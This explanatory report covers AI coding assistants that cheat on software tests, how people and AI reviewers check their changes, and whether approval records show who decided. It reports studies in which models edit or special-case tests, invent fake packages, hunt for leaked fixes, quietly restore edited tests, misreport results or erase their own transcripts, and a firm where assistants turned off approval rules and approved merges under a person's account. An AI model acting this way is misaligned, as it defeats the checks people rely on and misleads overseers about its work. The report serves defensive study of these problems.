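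In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects, with three runs per task. Gui blocked the network and removed every later commit, so there was no finished fix to find. Nearly every model still searched for one, first in the project's history and then elsewhere on the machine. On a developer's own computer, such a search could reach other projects and stored passwords.

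Gui argues that models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answers. Gui could not observe that training, but the Qwen Team's results make the explanation plausible. Without the monitor, a growing share of the model's passes during training relied on shortcuts.

### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

On ordinary tasks, researchers have to judge case by case whether an assistant passed the tests without cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by using tests that contradict the task description. If the description requires a function to return 4, a "one-off" version of the task changes the test to expect 5. A "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another that expects 5. The instructions tell the assistant to follow the description and to stop if the tests are wrong, so an assistant that passes must have cheated.

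The benchmark has 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 short puzzles from LiveCodeBench, each in both versions. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, against their instructions. GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, also often left the tests alone and instead wrote code that behaved differently when tested.

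Stricter instructions reduced cheating much more on puzzles than on repository tasks. Moving from loose to strict wording cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on conflicting puzzles, but only from 66% to 54% on conflicting repository tasks. Letting GPT-5 end the task by asking for a person cut the repository rate further, from 54% to 9%. The same option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran the puzzles with newer models. Each assistant worked in a sealed container without a network connection. A program outside the container recorded every tool call and added a cryptographic signature, so that any later change to the record could be detected. After the container stopped, the system copied the files and ran the original, correct tests on the copy.

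Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120. Each time a model cheated, it fitted its code to the faulty test. No model passed a conflicting task, so all of Sonnet's passes were on one-off tasks, where its pass rate was 43%.

One added sentence in the prompt prevented most of Sonnet's cheating. On the same 60 one-off tasks, Sonnet cheated 22 times with no notice, 8 times when the prompt announced an AI reviewer, and 6 times when it announced a human reviewer. It also cheated 6 times when the prompt said "This session is recorded," but only once when the prompt plainly told it not to special-case tests. Sonnet still passed 28 or 29 of 30 ordinary tasks under every wording. Because the plain instruction worked best without mentioning an observer, the notices may have worked by making the rule more prominent.

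To test whether Sonnet would hide its cheating, Ghosh ran another experiment in which the prompt offered an extra tool and falsely described it as unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, and never through that tool.

Sonnet and Opus cheated 52 times and never mentioned the special case while they worked. But when Ghosh asked for a final report, the three models disclosed it in all 55 cheats. An AI judge also caught all 55, while fixed rules applied to the record caught 27.

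This perfect detection rate may not carry over to real projects. Ghosh tested only single functions and one company's models, and the judge was itself Claude Sonnet 5.5. In ImpossibleBench, AI judges caught 86% to 89% of cheats on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on repository tasks. They sometimes accepted excuses, such as the claim that the code contradicted the description for "backward compatibility".

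The studies disagree about when assistants take shortcuts. Gui's models usually started searching only after they got stuck, most often on the hardest tasks. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible versions of easier tasks. In Truthgate, 16 of the 55 cheats were in the first version of the code, before any test had run. A longer series of failed tests didn't make a cheat more likely. A guard that steps in only after repeated failures would therefore miss many of these cases.

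### Invented dependencies

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) studied assistants that install a project's libraries and get its tests running. Each project in the study needed a package that the assistant couldn't legitimately obtain, such as one on a private server. The tests could pass only if the assistant invented a replacement or changed the tests.

In the harness SetupX, the model Qwen3.5 Plus produced a fake package in all 16 runs without a rule against it. With a ban in the prompt, it still did so in 15 of 24 runs. In a later comparison, all 12 runs with the ban in the prompt produced a fake package, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. A ban in the project's contribution guide had less effect, and 21 of 24 runs produced a fake package, partly because many assistants never opened the guide.

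Some assistants acknowledged the ban and then explained it away. One described its fake package as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround."

Matter then built a simpler harness to compare remedies. The table shows how many runs out of 16 passed the tests illegitimately.

| Added to the basic setup | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
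| A general policy against cheating | 16 | 16 |
| The policy and the reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| The policy with an explicit ban on stand-ins | 14 | 3 |
| The policy with the ban, and the reporting tool | 2 | 0 |
| A strict prompt with the ban and an order to stop | 3 | 0 |
| The strict prompt and the tool, with the run ending after a report | 0 | 0 |

The most effective combinations named the forbidden behaviour and gave the assistant a way to stop. But giving it a way to stop didn't transfer easily to another harness, Repo2Run. There, Qwen3.5-Plus still got the tests to pass in all 16 runs when it had to report problems through a text command, and in 13 when it had a proper tool to report them. The number fell to zero only after Matter also replaced Repo2Run's prompt, which put more emphasis on passing tests.

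### What newer models do

A model's cheating rate depends heavily on the test. Opus 5.5 cheated on 2.8% of Ghosh's impossible puzzles but in about 30% of runs on a benchmark described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). These figures can't show how often a model cheats in ordinary work.

Newer models don't always cheat less. METR, which evaluates AI models, found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR was estimating how long a software task the model could complete. The estimate was 11.3 hours under one way of handling the cheated runs. It rose to over 270 hours when METR counted those runs as successes, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

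OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes very hard security puzzles with a planted shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in none. On coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol gave misleading final reports four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI cautions that a rate of zero on one test doesn't establish how the model behaves elsewhere.

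Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on the benchmark that peralice describes. In one environment, its rate fell from 34% to 7% when a line in the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a few days and peralice calls the findings tentative, but they suggest that a low cheating rate on a test the model can recognise could overstate its honesty in normal use.

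Fable 5.2 also gave false descriptions of some of its solutions, with numbers that didn't match its code. The descriptions were convincing enough that peralice at first suspected the grader's flags were false alarms. Asking for a final report takes little effort and worked well in Truthgate, but a team can't rely on it alone.

### Protecting tests and CI settings

A CI service can ignore the assistant's version of the tests by running the code from the assistant's branch with the tests, fixtures and test settings from the protected main branch. The service must read its own configuration from main, because otherwise the assistant's change could remove this step. It should delete the assistant's test folder before copying in the protected one, since some test frameworks automatically load any helper files left there.

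CI should also do a clean install of libraries from their official sources. A fake package that exists only on the assistant's machine will then be missing, and the tests will fail. If the assistant commits the fake package to the repository, the package will appear in the diff.

The closest measurement comes from ImpossibleBench, where Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only and reversed any edits before scoring. This largely preserved performance on ordinary tasks. It worked especially well against cheating by Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests. However, it couldn't stop assistants from fitting their code to the tests.

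Protected tests also reject legitimate updates. The shop's corrected code fails the old test because that test's order has no delivery date. CI can run both versions of the tests and list the old ones that now fail, so a person can confirm each failure. The shop should expect failures only in the wholesale tests. A failing retail test would mean the change had broken something the plan was supposed to preserve.

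Another option is to require an owner's approval for changes to the tests. On GitHub, a file called CODEOWNERS assigns people to particular paths, and a branch rule can require their approval for any edit there. The list should include the tests, fixtures, CI configuration and CODEOWNERS itself. Some paths are easy to miss because test settings may be in a general project file. Most new features also need new tests, so owners may get many requests, and an owner who doesn't know the contract can't tell whether a new date is correct or was chosen to make the test pass. The approval rule also doesn't cover code written just to pass the unchanged tests.

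### Hidden tests

An assistant can't easily fit its code to tests it has never seen. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating on the repository tasks fell to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer ordinary tasks.

Somebody has to write and maintain hidden tests, and keep them out of the repository and anywhere else the assistant can read. Each failure reported to the assistant also reveals a little about the tests, and after enough attempts, the reports together may show what a hidden test requires even if the assistant has never read it.

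Hidden tests can also check for features that nobody requested. *The Verification Horizon* gives the example of a task whose entire description was "do-while loop". The tests also required support for two unrelated operators, so a correct loop alone would have failed.

### Testing the tests

A new test for a bug fix should fail on the old code and pass on the new code. CI can check this by running the test on both versions, which exposes tests that would pass whatever the code did. The Qwen Team requires this for every training task.

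The check can't show that the test requires the right behavior. In one of the Qwen Team's examples, the task was to add code for deleting a dataset, and the test required an output message with a spelling mistake. A test like this fails on the old code, which can't delete anything, and passes on the reference solution, but it also rejects a correct solution that spells the message properly. The shop's first test for ten working days also failed on the old code, but it counted from the wrong date.

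Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. A tool inserts small faults into the code and runs the tests after each one. If the tests still pass, they failed to detect the fault. Dhruv and colleagues ran a simple version of this check on their physics benchmark.

Suppose the shop's corrected function has one test, in which an order is both invoiced and delivered on 10 May 2027 and the expected due date is 25 May.

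| Inserted fault | Date returned | Noticed? |
|---|---|---|
| 11 working days instead of 10 | 26 May | Yes |
| British holidays instead of German ones | 24 May | Yes |
| Invoice date instead of delivery date | 25 May | No |

The tests detected two of the three faults, for a mutation score of 67%. To detect the third, the test needs an order with different invoice and delivery dates. Mutation tools mostly change numbers and operators, so a developer might have to insert this fault by hand.

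Mutation testing is a useful guard against an assistant weakening a test, because the score will usually drop. But a high score doesn't show that the code is correct. The shop's first version, which wrongly counted from the invoice date, would have scored 100% on the first two faults.

Mutation testing is also slow. With 500 faults and tests that take two minutes, running the tests for one fault after another takes almost 17 hours, so teams may insert faults only in the changed lines. Some inserted faults don't affect the program's behaviour, and no tool can identify all of these, so a person may have to examine the faults that the tests miss.

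### A record the assistant cannot edit

The final diff does not always show what happened during a task. In three of Ghosh's runs, Sonnet disabled the impossible comparison in the test file, ran the tests and then restored the original. The finished files showed no sign of this, but the signed record contained both edits. In five of another 40 runs, Sonnet wrote a report saying the tests had passed when it had not yet run them. The tests then failed, and it corrected the report each time.

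A record is less useful if the assistant can change it. Ghosh demonstrated this with a scripted agent that read a planted password, sent it out and then deleted those steps from its own transcript. A keyword-based judge that read the transcript found nothing wrong, while the signed record still held every step. Sonnet never edited its transcript in 40 runs where it had the same opportunity, so the demonstration shows that such tampering is possible, not that models usually do it.

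A team that records every step still has to work out which ones matter. In those 40 runs, the AI judge found the one fitted solution but missed an attempt to reach the network, which the operating system's counter had registered. Fixed rules caught that attempt but missed the fitted solution. Ghosh recommends giving the judge the signed record. The signatures are reliable only if the assistant can't reach the signing key, and the record prevents nothing unless a person or program examines it before the merge.

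## How well do people review the assistant's changes?

Before a merge, a person can read the diff and compare it with what the project needs. Reviewers can use knowledge that isn't built into any automatic check, such as the terms of the online shop's wholesale contract. But review helps only if somebody reads the change closely enough to notice what is wrong with it.

### How often people review

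*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted the recorded reviews of 33,596 pull requests written by AI assistants. The pull requests all came from GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity.

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| By AI only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| By AI and people | 4,034 | 12.0% |
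| By people only | 1,316 | 3.9% |

People visibly took part in 15.9% of the pull requests, but they may have read the code in others, because public records don't show who read it without commenting. Duma and colleagues count a pull request as having no review if a maintainer merged it without commenting, whether or not the maintainer read the code.

The 15.9% also includes participation that was hardly review. Of the human comments, 28% were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a formatting error, and 7% were commands to other automation. The remaining 65% ranged from detailed criticism to "thanks" and "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me"). Duma and colleagues tried to identify the substantive comments, but their annotators disagreed too often.

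These low numbers don't seem to result from AI authorship. In repositories where the researchers could compare the two kinds of author, people visibly took part in 30.1% of the assistants' pull requests and 30.8% of the human authors'. But among pull requests that received a review, people were the only reviewers for 25% of those by human authors and 8% of those by assistants.

The share of pull requests with no recorded review varied far more between projects than between authors. Among the assistants' pull requests, it was 29% in repositories with a comparison group and about 74% in the others, as inferred from the published counts. All of these projects are public, so the figures may not apply to companies that require approval before merging any change.

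When people do get involved, they may have more to discuss. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. It also cites an analysis of 19,450 comments on assistants' pull requests, in which reviewers often raised documentation, code structure, style, testing and security as well as whether the code worked.

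### What projects accept and reject

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) studied the same 33,596 pull requests and found that projects had merged 24,014 (71.48%). Only 5,350 had any visible human participation, so projects must have merged at least 18,664 (78% of all merges) without any.

Merge rates varied with the task, from 84% for documentation to 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance improvements. They also varied with the assistant, from 82.59% for OpenAI Codex to 43.04% for GitHub Copilot.

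Unmerged pull requests tended to change more lines and fail more checks than merged ones. In a randomly chosen pair, one merged and one unmerged, the unmerged one was 17 percentage points more likely to have changed more lines than to have changed fewer. The corresponding gap for failed checks was 24 points. When Ehsani and colleagues put all their measures into one statistical model, a thousand extra lines went with a drop of only about 0.3% in the odds of merging, while each additional failed check went with a drop of about 15%.

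At the average merge rate, the odds of a merge are about 2.5 to 1. One failed check would reduce them to about 2.1 to 1, a merge rate of 68%, and four would bring the rate down to 57%. The failed checks didn't necessarily cause the rejections. Some checks block a merge by themselves, but a maintainer may also lose interest in a change for another reason and leave its checks failing.

Rejections often have nothing to do with the quality of the code. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars, excluding pull requests that only bots had reviewed. They found a technical failure in 35.7%, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work or going stale. The remaining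 33.1% had no visible reason.

Ehsani and colleagues also assigned a main reason to each rejected change. Of the 562 they could still open, 228 had closed without meaningful human involvement, 142 were duplicates, 99 had failed the project's build or tests, and only 34 were rejected mainly for incorrect or incomplete code. In this sample, failed automatic checks accounted for about three times as many rejections as faults that reviewers pointed out in the code. Some of the abandoned changes were probably faulty too, but nobody recorded the faults.

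### Why a merge is not proof of quality

A merge shows that the change was allowed by a person or a rule. Peralta and colleagues found that 79.1% of 364 merged pull requests had no visible request for revisions and no commits by a reviewer. In 7.7%, the assistant revised its work after feedback. In another 7.7%, reviewers added commits, often to supply missing tests or make the code follow the project's conventions.

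These patterns make it hard to compare assistants by merge rate. Reviewers had asked for revisions or added commits in 29 of the 49 merged Copilot pull requests, but in only 1 of the 167 from Codex. Codex may have written better code, or it may have worked mostly in projects where reviewers question changes less, and the records fit both explanations.

Projects also decide whether to merge a change before anybody has used it, and neither study followed the changes afterwards. The shop's first version of its payment terms would count as a success in both datasets, because it passed every check and no reviewer objected. The shop would learn of the fault only when a customer complained about an early reminder. Counting how many changes a team later reverts would be a better measure, although it also misses faults that nobody has noticed yet.

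### How many faults reviewers catch

The most direct way to test reviewers would be to plant known faults in AI-written code and count how many they find. The few controlled experiments that come close to this don't give a general rate at which human reviewers catch faults in assistants' pull requests.

The largest study is *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* by Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026). Each of the 385 participants reviewed a set of changes and decided whether to accept a proposed revision to the code. The researchers varied whether the revision was correct, whether the code was simple or complex, and whether the revision was labelled as coming from a human or an AI.

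Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. A project therefore can't assume that marking pull requests as AI-generated will make reviewers catch more mistakes, although the experiment tested single revisions and not whole pull requests.

Two smaller laboratory studies did find that knowing the source of code affects how people review it, according to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). In one, from 2020, 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when they were labelled as machine-written. That study used changes from an older kind of repair program. In the other, 28 participants had to check and repair code from a language model. Those who knew its source put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better.

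Older experiments on human-written code suggest what might help. In *The effects of change-decomposition on code review* (2018), di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues gave developers either one tangled change or the same change split into logical parts. Reviewers of the split version reported fewer false problems and looked more often at the surrounding code, but they didn't find more of the real defects. Small, separate pull requests are easier to read, but this result gives little reason to expect splitting alone to expose a fault like the wrong start date in the shop's payment terms.

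### How reviewers say they decide

For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each person answered the same questions twice, once about human-written changes and once about changes generated mainly by AI.

| Answer | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
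| Tests of the risky behaviour are what most often justifies approval | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Own reasoning through the critical cases is what most often justifies approval | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Runs or inspects tests to verify difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrites some of the logic to verify it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Blocks approval while a doubt remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves and documents the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

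Respondents used tests more when reviewing AI-written changes but were less willing to treat tests as a reason to approve them. These answers are compatible because running a test is a good way to investigate a change, but an assistant that misunderstood the task may have written the same misunderstanding into the test. Some respondents complained of superficial generated tests. Nearly a quarter of respondents still named tests as their usual reason to approve an AI-written change.

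Reviewers of human-written code can also rely on its author. For difficult logic, 52.6% said they sometimes trusted the author's reasoning, while only 15.0% said they would trust AI output if the tests passed. The most common basis for trusting human-written code was the author's track record, which 77.9% selected. For AI-written code, 57.5% selected the expertise of the person who had prompted the assistant, and 32.3% selected the tool's reputation.

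Of the 225 people who answered a question about what made AI-written changes harder to approve, 158 described some difficulty. The most common difficulty was missing project context, mentioned in 40.5% of those 158 answers. One respondent wrote that AI "usually only sees a small portion of the system". Almost 30% mentioned code that looked right but wasn't, and a similar share said that nobody could explain or answer for the change.

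The survey records what people say they do, and several things could exaggerate the contrast. The question about human authors always came first, with the AI version on the same page, so respondents could see what the researchers were comparing. They may also have pictured a trusted colleague when answering the question about human authors and a stranger's bulk submission when answering the one about AI.

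Other studies also show little sign of the claimed strictness. Singh and colleagues detected no effect of an AI label, and Duma and colleagues found that humans participated at about the same rate whether the author was a person or an AI. This may be partly because reviewers are strict with the changes they choose to examine but let many others through without comment. People who volunteer for a survey on review may also be more careful than most.

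### What a reviewable pull request contains

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, which appears to draw on the same survey, Rahman and colleagues distinguish between correct changes and reviewable ones. A correct change can be unreviewable if it gives no reasons and touches half the project, while reviewers can easily assess an unfinished change whose limits are clear. Respondents wanted a limited scope, reasons that refer to the project, evidence beyond a passing CI run, a contributor who answers questions and someone to maintain the code after it is merged.

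For AI-written changes, 47.7% of them put a clear statement of intent and constraints among the most useful items to read first. A minimal reproduction of the problem or a test written first came next, at 37.7%, followed by a summary of which parts were generated and which a person had edited, at 35.6%. Only 11.7% chose such a summary for human-written changes. While 33.9% wanted a contributor to state that they could explain and maintain the change, only 12.6% chose naming a maintenance owner.

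For the corrected payment terms, the shop's developer might write:

```text
Why:          the wholesale contract (attached, section 4) counts the
              ten working days from delivery, not from the invoice
Changes:      payment_due in billing/wholesale.py, and its test
Leaves alone: retail due dates, late fees
I checked:    an order that arrived eight working days after its
              invoice, worked out by hand from the contract
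Not checked:  orders that arrive in several deliveries
Generated:    all the code; I chose the dates in the test
Owner:        I can explain and maintain this change
```

A reviewer can now compare the rule with the contract instead of guessing it from the code. The "Leaves alone" line also helps with a fault that the scope test missed, because a reviewer who has just read that late fees stay the same has good reason to question the edit that raised them to 10%.

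The description is much less useful if the assistant writes it alone, because it would then repeat any mistake the assistant made in reading the contract. Rahman and colleagues recommend that contributors state which claims they personally verified and supply evidence that lets a reviewer test those claims.

Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories. Of these, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

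Judging whether the evidence fits the change is hard. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) built a tool to do this for four kinds of evidence, such as whether new logic comes with a unit test. For comparison, two people labelled 25 pull requests by hand. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.154, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The tool matched the final labels in only 4% to 60% of cases, depending on the kind of evidence, below the 80% minimum the researchers had set.

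Dautovi and Wu also ran the tool on 1,454 pairs of pull requests, one by an assistant and one by a person in the same repository. The tool reported that the assistants' work lacked evidence less often, the opposite of what they had expected. Adjusting for size, linked issues and included tests reduced the gap by 34% to 60%. Because the tool matched human labels so poorly, the comparison is weak evidence of who tests more thoroughly. It does suggest that a well-presented pull request can look better verified than it is, at least to a language model.

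### Whether AI should review the code instead

Many changes merge without a visible human review. Some people, including the software engineering researcher Martin Monperrus, argue that AI reviewers should take over inspection. An AI reviewer can comment on every pull request, and boredom doesn't affect its reviews. In Duma and colleagues' data, AI tools already write 72% of the review comments on assistants' pull requests.

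Researchers have already tested AI reviewers on planted faults. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write scientific code, a program applies fixed checks and another model reviews the result. Its developers planted 65 defects and added 69 sound changes as controls. The fixed checks stopped 18 of the defects, so most reached a commit when there was no reviewer. The reviewer rejected 46 of the other 47, 44 of them because of the planted defect.

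The review also raised many false alarms. The models that the developers tried as reviewers caught between 31 and 46 of 47 defects and rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 sound changes. The developers chose GPT-5.6 Sol, which caught the most defects but also rejected the most sound changes (58%). If one change in ten were faulty, it would, at those rates, reject about five sound changes for every faulty one it caught. That may be acceptable when another AI agent answers the objections, but a team of people would probably stop reading them.

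AI reviewers do much worse when finding a fault requires knowledge from outside the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested them on five short functions, each of which broke a convention of its field that the code didn't state. One function estimated interest rates between two known points using a straight line, where the convention is to use logarithms. In all five runs, the AI reviewer flagged the order of the data instead and declared the calculation correct. It did better on a function that charged a flat rate of tax, because the arithmetic looks suspicious to anyone who knows how tax brackets work.

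Using reviewers from several providers could help if models from different companies make different mistakes. The same paper tested this with four models from three families over 100 runs. Detection still ranged from 0% to 100%, varying with the model family and with how much the fault depended on specialist knowledge. A second provider's model may catch what the first one missed, but if the necessary fact isn't in the code or the request, as with the shop's payment terms, every model has to guess it.

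The experiment used only five functions, and such small tests can easily mislead. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared four ways of running an AI review on the same eight cases and could not show that any of them found more planted defects than the others. Even if one method beat another in five cases and tied in the other three, the difference would not meet the usual 5% threshold. If the methods were equally good, all five untied cases would still favour the same one 6.25% of the time, or 2 × (1/2)⁵. A method would need at least six wins and no losses to meet the threshold.

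An AI review can also influence where a person looks. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an automatic review to start from. Those who had one focused on the places it pointed to. They found more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. The AI reviewers of 2024 were much weaker than current ones, but a better reviewer might make people even less likely to look elsewhere.

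Companies are nevertheless moving from AI comments to AI approval. Anthropic's earlier tool, *Code Review*, comments on pull requests but does not approve or block them, according to its documentation. InfoQ (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the tool, and that engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. The 1% figure may leave out wrong comments that engineers ignored without marking, and it does not count the faults the tool missed.

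Claude Ship, which Anthropic released as a beta in November 2026, can also approve changes. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the three agents it combines. Code Review looks for faults. PR Steward responds to feedback and repairs failing checks, but doesn't approve or merge changes. Claude Approvals applies a policy kept in a file in the team's repository. According to Anthropic's *Claude Ship* page, the policy can let the agent approve routine changes, require named people to approve riskier ones, and set whether the author's own approval counts.

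Anthropic reports that its Claude Code team, which uses automated review as part of a wider process, merged more than twice as many pull requests in September as in June, while the share it later reverted fell by over 40%. The figures are encouraging, but Anthropic gives no comparison group, and the models and the team's habits may have changed over the same months. The number of reverted changes may also have risen. If merges exactly doubled and the share reverted fell by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes in September than in June.

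Anthropic recommends that most customers start in an observe-only mode, in which Claude Approvals posts its decisions but approves nothing. A team can turn on enforcement once those decisions match its reviewers' decisions. This is a sensible precaution against an agent that approves too much, but it uses the reviewers' decisions as the standard. If the shop's reviewers had approved the wrong payment terms, an agent that also approved them would have counted as a match. The shop could learn more by adding a few old changes that later turned out to be faulty and checking whether the agent or the reviewers stop them.

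## Can the record show who approved a change?

A merge gate counts approvals by account. It can confirm that an approval came from an account other than the author's, but not that a person was using that account at the time. An assistant can now write a change from one developer's account and approve it from another's.

Companies usually require approval to achieve separation of duties, meaning that no one person can both make a change and put it into effect. An auditor tests this by picking some past changes and asking who approved each one, and whether they approved the exact revision (a fixed state of the code, which Git identifies by a hash) that merged. The auditor also asks whether the required checks had passed by the time it merged, and whether anything reached the product by another route.

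### What two standards require

Software companies often commission a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses their controls over their systems. The criteria come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *Trust Services Criteria* (2020). Criterion CC8.1 requires a company to take steps that include authorising, documenting, testing and approving changes to infrastructure, data, software and procedures. The notes under the criterion describe authorisation before development starts, testing and approval before the change takes effect, and a process for urgent changes.

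CC8.1 doesn't mention pull requests or require two people to review each change. Under CC6.3, companies should consider separation of duties when they grant access. AICPA revised its notes in 2022, and a summary by the audit firm Wolf & Company, *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, is stricter, saying that nobody should be able to approve or test their own work. The criteria may soon change again, as AICPA is taking comments on a new draft until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

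*Source*, part of the SLSA standard for protecting software against tampering, defines four levels for how a project manages its code. Level 1 requires version control. Level 2 adds a reliable history with tamper-resistant evidence of each change, and level 3 adds continuous enforcement of the project's technical controls. At level 4, at least two "trusted persons" must agree to the final revision of every change on a protected branch. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation authorises to propose and approve changes.

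Under this rule, the number of reviewers depends on whose account the assistant uses. If a developer submits the assistant's code, the developer counts as one of the two people, so only one other person has to review it. If the assistant submits the code from its own account, two people have to review it. SLSA lets an organisation exempt a trusted robot, such as a bot that moves code between repositories, but only if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. An assistant that takes instructions from one developer would probably not qualify.

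### Twelve weeks at Bashi AI

In *Who Approved This?*, Adam Manji (2026) studied his own firm while it prepared for a SOC 2 audit. He is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software for investment funds. He examined all 786 pull requests that the firm merged into its product repository between 21 July and 16 October 2026, and linked 657 of them (83.6%) to coding agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, and the other 428 had no marker but came from his own account. Saved transcripts support including the unmarked ones, since they show that an assistant opened 330 of the 342 he could check.

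Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once. Some wrote changes, one reviewed pull requests from the firm's two engineers, and another ran the merges. They all used his GitHub account, which could also change the merge gate's settings. The engineers used assistants through their own accounts.

The gate required one check to pass and an account other than the author's to approve the change. The firm tightened the gate in stages. The table leaves out 63 automatic updates to outside packages.

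| Period | Merges | Approval and passing check, both before the merge and on the merged revision |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, into main | 263 | 263 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, into other branches | 10 | 4 |

Every merge into main in the enforced period had the required evidence, but for 71 of the 263 merges (27%), the only evidence was an approval that an assistant had submitted through Manji's account. GitHub recorded all 71 as ordinary approvals by Manji, the technical lead. In 57 of the 71 merges, the change also had an assistant's marker.

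The other 192 merges had an approval from an engineer's account, but this doesn't prove that a person reviewed them. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines. One engineer told him that review agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review, and that the engineer then checked their findings and decided what to post.

Manji could tell from the transcripts on his own machine which commands an assistant had issued. From 28 September, his account approved 86 pull requests other than package updates, and an assistant submitted all 86 approvals. His account also made 317 merges. Assistants issued the command for 262 of them and had set up automatic merging for another 24. Manji checked 30 of the matched approvals and merges by hand, and 29 were correct.

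The transcripts do not show who decided to approve each change. Manji made some of the decisions himself and had an assistant pass them on, and he left others to assistants. Both kinds of decision left the same record, and he kept no note of which was which, so nobody can now find out how many of the 71 merges were approved without a person deciding.

The 27% reflects how one manager delegated work in a team of three over two weeks, so the figure may be very different at other firms. Manji also directed the assistants, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with an assistant's help, and no auditor has assessed his evidence. But any platform that identifies people only by their accounts has the same weakness, because it can't distinguish a person's approval from one that an assistant submits while logged in as that person. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* also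 warns that shared accounts for automated services can weaken an audit trail.

### Where the evidence was missing

Most merges in the setup period lacked an approval because administrators could merge without one. During the five-day transition, assistants turned enforcement off for individual merges and then back on, mostly under a recorded emergency change. Of the 18 merges without full evidence in that transition, 14 were approved later and 4 never were. Manji expects an auditor to treat these two groups differently, since CC8.1 provides for emergencies. Under SLSA, each lapse in enforcement would also restart the period for which the firm could claim continuous enforcement.

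An assistant had made every change to the gate's settings that Manji found in the transcripts. This was possible because the account that approved changes could also suspend the rule requiring approval.

While enforcement was off, a merge script wrongly recorded that four merges had passed their checks. It had read a summary of the pull request's status instead of the result of the required check. The firm's change log contained the same error.

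The remaining gaps were on branches that the gate didn't protect. On 14 October, an assistant merged seven linked pull requests into one another in 58 seconds. Six of these merges relied on approvals of an earlier revision, and their checks started only after the merges. The gate kept the combined change out of main until an engineer had approved it again and the check had passed. The firm intended to protect some branches and not others, but the final approval covered 1,325 changed lines in 56 files, and nobody can tell from the record how closely the engineer read them.

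### A test for one merge

Manji found these gaps by recalculating the evidence for each merge from GitHub's records, without relying on the gate. If H is the last commit in the pull request, the test is:

```text
approved = an account other than the author's approved H before
           the merge, and that approval was still in force
checked  = the latest run of the required check on H to start before
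           the merge also finished before it, and succeeded
pass     = approved and checked
```

Suppose the online shop merges three pull requests in one day. Ines and Tomas are its two developers.

| | Payment terms | Reminder emails | Invoice page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's account | Ines | Ines | Tomas |
| Last commit | `a41f` | `c902` | `e77b` |
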